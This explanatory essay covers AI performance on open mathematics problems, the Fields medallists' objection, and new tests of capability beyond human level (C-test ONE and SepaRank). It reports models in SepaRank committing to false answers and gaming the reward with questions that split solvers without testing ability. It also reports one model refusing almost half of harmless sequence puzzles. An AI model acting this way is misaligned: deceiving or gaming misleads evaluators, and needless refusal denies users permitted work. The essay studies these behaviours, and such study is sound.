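People raised the record from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so they show that AI can help push a known method further than anyone had. Extrapolation would require a new method, and the 3SUM result is better evidence of extrapolation because experts thought no such algorithm could exist.

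### Unsolved does not always mean hard

A problem may be open because thousands of people have failed to solve it or because nobody has tried. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and turned out to need only modest effort from a person or an AI. A model that solves one of these has outperformed only the few people who worked on it, and they may have spent just an afternoon on it. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to select problems. In August 2026, he estimated that AI had solved only about three to five Erdős problems that met the standard he used for his selection.

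Neglect can't explain the most important results, however. One of OpenAI's ten August results concerns how large a network must be before certain patterns are unavoidable. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who called this a major open problem that he "didn't necessarily expect to see solved in my lifetime".

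Gowers also noticed that almost all of the most celebrated results at the time were counterexamples. A computer has an advantage in finding these because it can try many more candidates than a person can, and only one has to work. A proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many. But Gowers added that language models can also prove difficult statements. Three of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions were proofs, and so was the later result on the Riemann hypothesis.

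In all these cases, somebody had already stated the problem. The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that reaching that point can be the hard part. He describes a theorem of his own that was straightforward to prove, and straightforward to state exactly once he had the right definitions. The difficult part was sensing that there should be a theorem of that kind and finding concepts that made it easy to express. A list of open problems can't test this ability, because a problem gets onto the list only after someone has done that work.

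In September 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were good at long calculations, combining known techniques and searching enormous spaces. In Li and Litt's interview *Daniel Litt* (2026), he argues that they still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. The later Riemann proof doesn't settle the point, because its form makes it hard to tell whether its two ideas amount to a new theory or a very long combination of existing techniques.

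### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have objected to AI companies treating major open problems as a benchmark, though they accept that AI can solve such problems. Tao published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September 2026, a week after an AI had solved one of the biggest problems in the field (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 2026).

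The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until it could appear in a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, separating out the new methods or citing the work they build on. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will use up good problems without producing ideas. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

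This is partly an argument about construct validity. Solving a problem was good evidence of understanding because people couldn't solve it any other way. If a model can solve it without that understanding, the solution is no longer evidence of the same ability. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is the best example so far, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but most still don't know why. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

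Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gave the strongest reply in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two positive cubes never add up to a third. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next differences were always 6. This did not prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials.

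Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He thinks having both has been good for the subject, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong. For them, solving an open problem is itself the achievement, so a test that counts solutions measures what they value.

Gowers' reply is convincing about the aims of mathematics, but it doesn't restore the link between solving a problem and understanding it. His own experience suggests that the link is weak in machines. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models then succeeded without the insights from that work.

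Two other replies, which Proofs and Prompts published in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), question the standard of understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. For example, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but says universities and journals rewarded the number of results long before AI arrived. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain fundamentally limited in other ways.

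A test could score a model on how well it explains a proof. The model would receive the 17 million lines and write an account that teaches graduate students the main ideas, and examiners would then test the students on related problems. This would come closer to measuring what the medallists value. But while Lean can accept a proof that nobody understands, this test would again be limited by human understanding. A proof that no person could ever follow would score zero, however good the explanation.

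## Tests written by examiners weaker than the system tested

Examiners usually know the subject better than the candidates. Once AI systems are better at the subject than their examiners, the examiners may not know which questions are hard enough or what the right answers are.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions written by experts, already has problems with its answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) warns that flaws in the questions and answers, rather than real differences in ability, may partly explain models' scores. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites two analyses arguing that reliable answer keys for hard questions will become unaffordable or impossible once models are better than the people who write the keys.

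Proof checkers avoid this problem in mathematics because they can confirm an answer the examiner could never have found. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it, so a list of open problems has no scale of difficulty. Two proposals from 2026 try to do without a stronger examiner. In one, the examiner starts with the answer and builds the question from it. In the other, the models examine one another.

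### Building a question from its answer

Multiplying two large primes is much easier than factorising their product, so an examiner who chooses the primes can set a problem they could not have solved without knowing them. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, applies this idea to sequences. In his test, C-test ONE, the examiner only has to follow a rule to generate a sequence, but the model sees just the first terms and has to find the rule to give the next five.

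The difficulty score is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest program length that the Legg–Hutter score also uses and that nobody can compute in general. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a version that also counts how long the program runs:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it runs. The sum reflects the work of finding the program by trial and error. Suppose the best program for a sequence is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps. There are about a million programs of that length, and running each for 1,024 steps takes about a billion steps, or 2³⁰. The sequence's Kt is 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps in the search.

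Levin's version is computable in principle. Once someone has a program with a score of 40 bits, any better one must be shorter than 40 bits and finish within 2⁴⁰ steps. A computer could try all of these and abandon any that ran longer.

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in the original C-test in 1998 to rate the complexity of letter series like those in IQ tests. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that in early experiments, people did worse on series with a higher Kt, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. But the programs used to calculate Kt were in a minimal computer language that had no words for the planets or the months. A list of planets, which most people would continue easily, would have needed a long program and so had a high Kt.

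C-test ONE replaces the computer language with a language model, called the reference model, and the program with a hint in English. A sequence's difficulty is the lowest value found for

Kt = c(p | x) + log₂ τ

where x is the part of the sequence already shown, p is a hint that lets the reference model continue it correctly, c is the model's total surprise in bits at the words of the hint, and τ is the number of tokens it uses. If the model needs no hint, c is zero. Because the model has already seen part of the sequence, a hint that repeats something obvious costs little.

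### From 151 sequences to 51

Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to fit on one modest graphics card, as the main reference model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap commercial model, generated the rules and did most of the checking.

| Stage | Requirement | Sequences left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A model invents a rule and writes out the sequence | 151 |
| Validation | The rule gives the same terms when a model follows it again | 107 |
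| "Unquestionable" filter | No rival rule of similar cost continues the sequence differently | 71 |
| Certification | The reference model can continue the sequence from a hint | 51 |

For each sequence, Gemini received a theme, the number of facts to recall and the number of operations to apply to them. For one sequence, the theme was Michelin stars, with three facts and no operations. Its terms come in turn from the Michelin star levels, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and continues in the same way, with salty and bitter as the next two tastes. The 13th term is the second "2 stars".

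The next five terms are umami, friday, 3 stars, sweet and saturday. For validation, Gemini followed the rule from scratch three times, and at least two runs had to agree on all the terms. It then had to pass the same check again.

The unquestionable filter addresses the old objection that many rules fit the same terms in such puzzles. The series a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the third letter appears three times, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Neither rule is clearly simpler, so the original C-test rejected the series. In C-test ONE, Gemini writes rival rules that match the terms shown but then diverge, and the program adds standard ones, such as repeating those terms. If a rival is nearly as simple as the simplest description of the true rule, the test-taker has to see more terms.

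For the Michelin sequence, the cheapest description cost 131.5 bits. A rival counted as too close if it cost at most 20.6 bits more, which is the price of adding a short exception to a rule. The limit was therefore 152.1 bits. With only five terms shown, the rule "repeat these five terms" cost 138.9 bits, so the sequence failed the filter. With 13 terms shown, the cheapest rival cost 165.0 bits and the sequence passed. (The costs at this stage do not assume that the model has seen the sequence, because it could then copy the terms almost for free.)

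For certification, Qwen3-14B received the 13 terms and had to produce the next 20. Without a hint, it went back to "sweet" after "bitter", because only four tastes had appeared. The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, did not help. With the hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, the model succeeded using 1,184 tokens. Since log₂ 1,184 is 10.2, the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

Twelve other models then tried the sequence three times each and were right in 14 of the 36 attempts. The most common wrong answer again used four tastes. Gemini had proposed this rule as an alternative, and the filter had rejected it as too complex. But the traditional Western list has only four tastes, so continuing with "sweet" is hardly a reasoning error.

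In one higher-scoring sequence, at 302.9 bits, each term is a snooker ball and a number. The fourth term is "brown 71". The rule for the number multiplies the term's position by the ball's value (4 × 4 = 16), squares the result (256), sums the digits (13), adds the position (17), reverses the digits (71) and halves the answer if it is even. None of the twelve models continued the sequence correctly in 36 attempts, even after seeing 60 terms, although most got the colours right. Qwen3-14B, a much weaker model, could continue it only when given the full rule, but with that rule it could confirm the answer to a question that all the others got wrong.

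### What the twelve models scored

The models tended to succeed less often on more difficult sequences, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success rate.

| Difficulty in bits | Sequences | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

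Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each model's results. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, fell to one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits. He calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the supra-intelligence window because it leaves room to measure models stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

That window contains only ten sequences, three of them above 260 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of its attempts on the ten and solved two of them in most attempts. With so few sequences, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so it is uncertain where the window lies. GPT-6 Astra and later models were not among the twelve models and may already cover part of it.

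The ranking at the top is also uncertain because the results listed for Claude Fable 5.1 come partly from another model. Fable refused almost half of the requests, possibly because the sequences looked like attempts to get round its safety rules, and Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused requests to that other model.

Running time, the part that distinguishes Levin's measure from Kolmogorov's, hardly affected the results. Without it the correlation was −0.78 instead of −0.79. Even the number of characters in the full description with the lowest Kt gave a correlation of −0.70, and the data do not reliably distinguish Kt from several other measures of complexity. Running time had little effect partly because Kt counts only its logarithm, so a million tokens of reasoning would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more for tasks in which a model has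 to act over many steps.

### How far to trust the difficulty scores

A rule's difficulty in bits depends on the reference model. One rule reverses the names of the months, keeps the first three letters of each and adds a number, so the sequence starts yra1, yra2, hcr3. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", so the difficulty was 50.3 bits. Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, needed the whole rule, so the difficulty was 113.5 bits with the first and 127.7 with the second. The ranking of the twelve tested models was still nearly the same with each of the three reference models.

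The weakest of the three, Qwen3-8B, certified only 32 sequences, and its scores barely predicted which ones GPT-5.6 Sol would fail. A weaker examiner can test a stronger model, but it must at least be able to follow the rule. Nobody knows how much weaker the examiner can be before the method stops working.

Scores can be too high because the search for hints may miss one that uses fewer bits. "Months reversed" would have used 1.5 fewer bits for the months sequence, but the program never tried it. Two of the ten hardest sequences scored highly mainly because their descriptions spelled out lists such as the days of the week and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models continued these two correctly in 61% and 78% of attempts.

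Scores can also be too low. A rule based on encryption may be short and quick to run, yet produce terms that reveal nothing about it, so the sequence would get a low score despite being practically unsolvable. Qwen3-14B cannot work out such codes internally, so it never certifies these sequences, but a more capable reference model might.

The filter for rival rules also let some bad questions through. In one sequence, the rule repeats the words "Mary had a little lamb", numbered from 1, but the models continued the nursery rhyme. Hernández-Orallo found three such cases among the 51, all with scores below 150 bits. Leaving them out strengthened the correlation to −0.84. An error rate of 6% is tolerable, but he noticed the problem partly because the models agreed on the same "wrong" answer and he could see that it was reasonable. If a future model found a simpler rule that no person or examiner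 could recognise, its answer would be marked wrong.

A model can also score zero after working out most of the solution. One rule keeps two numbers, starting with 1 and 3. At each step it prints the smaller one as the symbol of the chemical element with that atomic number, then doubles it, returning to the start of the periodic table when it passes element 118. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling and the return to the start but missed that there were two numbers, so it scored zero. Claude Sonnet 5 was right every time, but the 60 terms shown included blocks of eight that appeared twice, so a model could have continued the sequence by copying without finding the rule.

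Sequences are a narrow kind of problem even when the scoring works. Legg and Hutter's survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), mentions the criticism that the original C-test is static, since the test-taker never acts or gathers evidence. C-test ONE is static too, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 can test a guess with the next move. The hardest rules are also arbitrary. The snooker rule is hard to find because someone combined six unrelated operations, and scientists don't expect nature to work that way. A model could become very good at such puzzles without getting better at finding a short law that explains many observations. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step, with difficulty based on how hard the solution is to find.

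### SuperARC and sequences without human culture

*SuperARC*, another recent test for superintelligence, also relies on complexity but tries to exclude human culture. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, use sequences of digits, some of them only zeros and ones. They estimate how complex a short sequence is from the results of running a very large number of small programs. A sequence counts as simple if many of these programs produce it.

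In one task, a model writes a formula or program that reproduces a sequence. For 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, a program could print those five numbers or multiply each position by two. Both reproduce the sequence, but only the second predicts that 12 comes next. As the sequences became more complex, the language models more often gave answers that, like the first program, only listed the given numbers. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones, and that none showed a clear breakthrough towards superintelligence.

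These results are weak evidence about current systems, since the models tested include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. For a sequence with no hidden pattern, printing the digits is also the best possible answer. In a separate prediction task, a model specialised in time series got the last digit right in 70% of the patterned binary sequences, while two others were barely better than guessing. The researchers used their own complexity method as the gold standard, so this comparison couldn't show whether the method was any good.

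Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of sequences and for not ruling out other reasonable continuations. He is defending a competing test, but the second criticism is serious because a short string of zeros and ones can often continue in several reasonable ways. SuperARC has the advantage that an AI system that had learned nothing from human writing could still take it. Such a system would fail C-test ONE because it wouldn't know the days of the week.

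### SepaRank: models that question one another

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) abandons an absolute scale of difficulty, arguing that examiners cannot know which tasks are both hard and checkable once models are more capable than the examiners. In its test, SepaRank, the models write the questions and are rated relative to one another, as chess players are in the Elo system.

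Earlier question-setting contests used only tasks that a computer can check. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), models set each other such tasks, and the results of weaker models helped to distinguish between stronger ones. But a contest between two models is easy to exploit. One model could ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. The other model would fail, but its failure would not be a measure of its intelligence.

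SepaRank therefore puts each question to several models and rewards the setter for dividing them. The setter writes a yes-or-no question and commits in advance to an answer, y, which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each of m solvers reports a probability, pᵢ, that the answer is 1. The setter's reward is

P = 4 × (1/m) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the solvers' probabilities. The sum measures how widely they are spread, and the 4 makes the highest possible reward 1. Suppose there are four solvers.

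| Question | Solvers' probabilities | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Is the number I am thinking of even? | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| A question that two solvers misunderstand | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 |

The setter earns nothing from a question that is too easy, or from a secret that sensible solvers know they can't guess. Each solver has a penalty, called the Brier loss:

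Lᵢ = (pᵢ − y)²

If the answer to the third question is yes, the first two solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81. The penalty encourages solvers to report what they believe. A solver that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, but 0.30 if it reports 1. Each round, the program compares a model's reward and average loss with those of the other models, then combines the two comparisons with equal weight.

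### Results from eleven models

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with eleven models, usually choosing five solvers for each question. In one version of the game, the setter wrote a short program and the solvers predicted whether it would return 0 or 1. In the other, the setter asked a question in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and the much older GPT-4o-mini came last.

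Some of the programs were subtle. GPT-5.5 wrote one that used "not a number", a value in the programming language Python that is not equal to itself. But if a program puts the same "not a number" object into two lists, Python treats the lists as equal. A solver has to know this to predict the result.

The models' SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with their average results on existing benchmarks. For individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.61 on school mathematics problems to 0.95 on a test of common sense. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eleven models. High correlations are also easier to get when the models differ greatly in ability, and almost any sensible test would rank GPT-5.5 above GPT-4o-mini. To save money, the researchers allowed as little reasoning as possible. This probably held back two of the Chinese models, since both did better in a later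 run with reasoning.

### The reward for false answers

The solvers' loss depends on the answer the setter committed to, even if that answer is false. In one game, a model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A solver that put 99% on "yes" would have had a loss of 0.98, almost the worst possible. After seeing this, another model decided to answer 50% to whatever that setter asked next.

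In the version with programs, 87% of the answers setters committed to matched what the program returned. False answers earned the setter 2.4 times as much reward on average, possibly because some solvers worked out the program's result while others predicted the false answer. *measuring intelligence beyond human* (arxiviq) reports that GPT-5.5, the overall winner, committed to a false answer 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and 92% of its programs contained comments, most of which explained the computation. It had the third-lowest loss as a solver but came fifth in the version with programs, because solvers rarely disagreed on its helpful questions.

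SepaRank therefore measures willingness to deceive as well as intelligence. For programs, this is easy to fix by running the program and using its result as the answer. Open questions have no such check, and they are where Han and colleagues most wanted to avoid needing a judge.

Setters also found ways to divide solvers without testing their ability. One setter asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list of five. Every solver could answer correctly and confidently, but the right answer differed between solvers, so the setter could earn a high reward. Setters reused successful questions, since all the models could see the earlier rounds. In the ordinary-language version, duplicates rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five, according to arxiviq.

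The contest also works poorly when one model is far ahead of the rest. If that model writes a question that only it can answer, the solvers should all report 0.5, and it scores nothing. To score well, it has to choose questions that some of the weaker models can answer. Its loss as a solver can't fall below zero. A model slightly better than the others and one vastly better could therefore get similar scores, unless the contest includes another model of comparable strength. Chess ratings also need strong opponents, but the stronger chess player gets full credit for every win.

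### Agreement with tests that people wrote

Both proposals cite agreement with conventional benchmarks as evidence that they measure something real. For ten of the models that took C-test ONE, rankings on the test and on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks had a correlation of 0.76. This is useful evidence within the range those benchmarks cover, but little evidence of whether a test still works above it, where people can't write the questions. The grandmasters' grades in Manheim's chess example would have passed the same kind of check until the programs became stronger than the grandmasters.

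No people took either new test. Hernández-Orallo uses "supra-intelligence" to mean difficulties beyond the models he tested, and some people might solve those sequences with a few days and a computer. Before calling a model superhuman on C-test ONE, someone would have to give the same sequences to a stated group of people under stated conditions. SepaRank would also need human players, and its scores would show only who did better within that particular group.

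Researchers can check a prediction from C-test ONE without understanding its hardest questions. If the test's scale is right, future models should usually solve sequences of about 200 bits before those of about 300. Hernández-Orallo has published the existing sequences with their rules, so they may be in a later model's training data. Researchers could generate new ones for about $140 in Gemini fees per 100 valid sequences. A correct prediction would support the scale for sequences, but researchers would still need to test whether models that score higher on it are also better at anything else.

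SepaRank has no fixed scale to check in this way. Researchers could let only older, weaker models write the questions, use those questions to rank today's models, and compare that ranking with results on problems whose answers are known. This would test how well weak examiners can judge strong systems, but only on problems that somebody has already solved.
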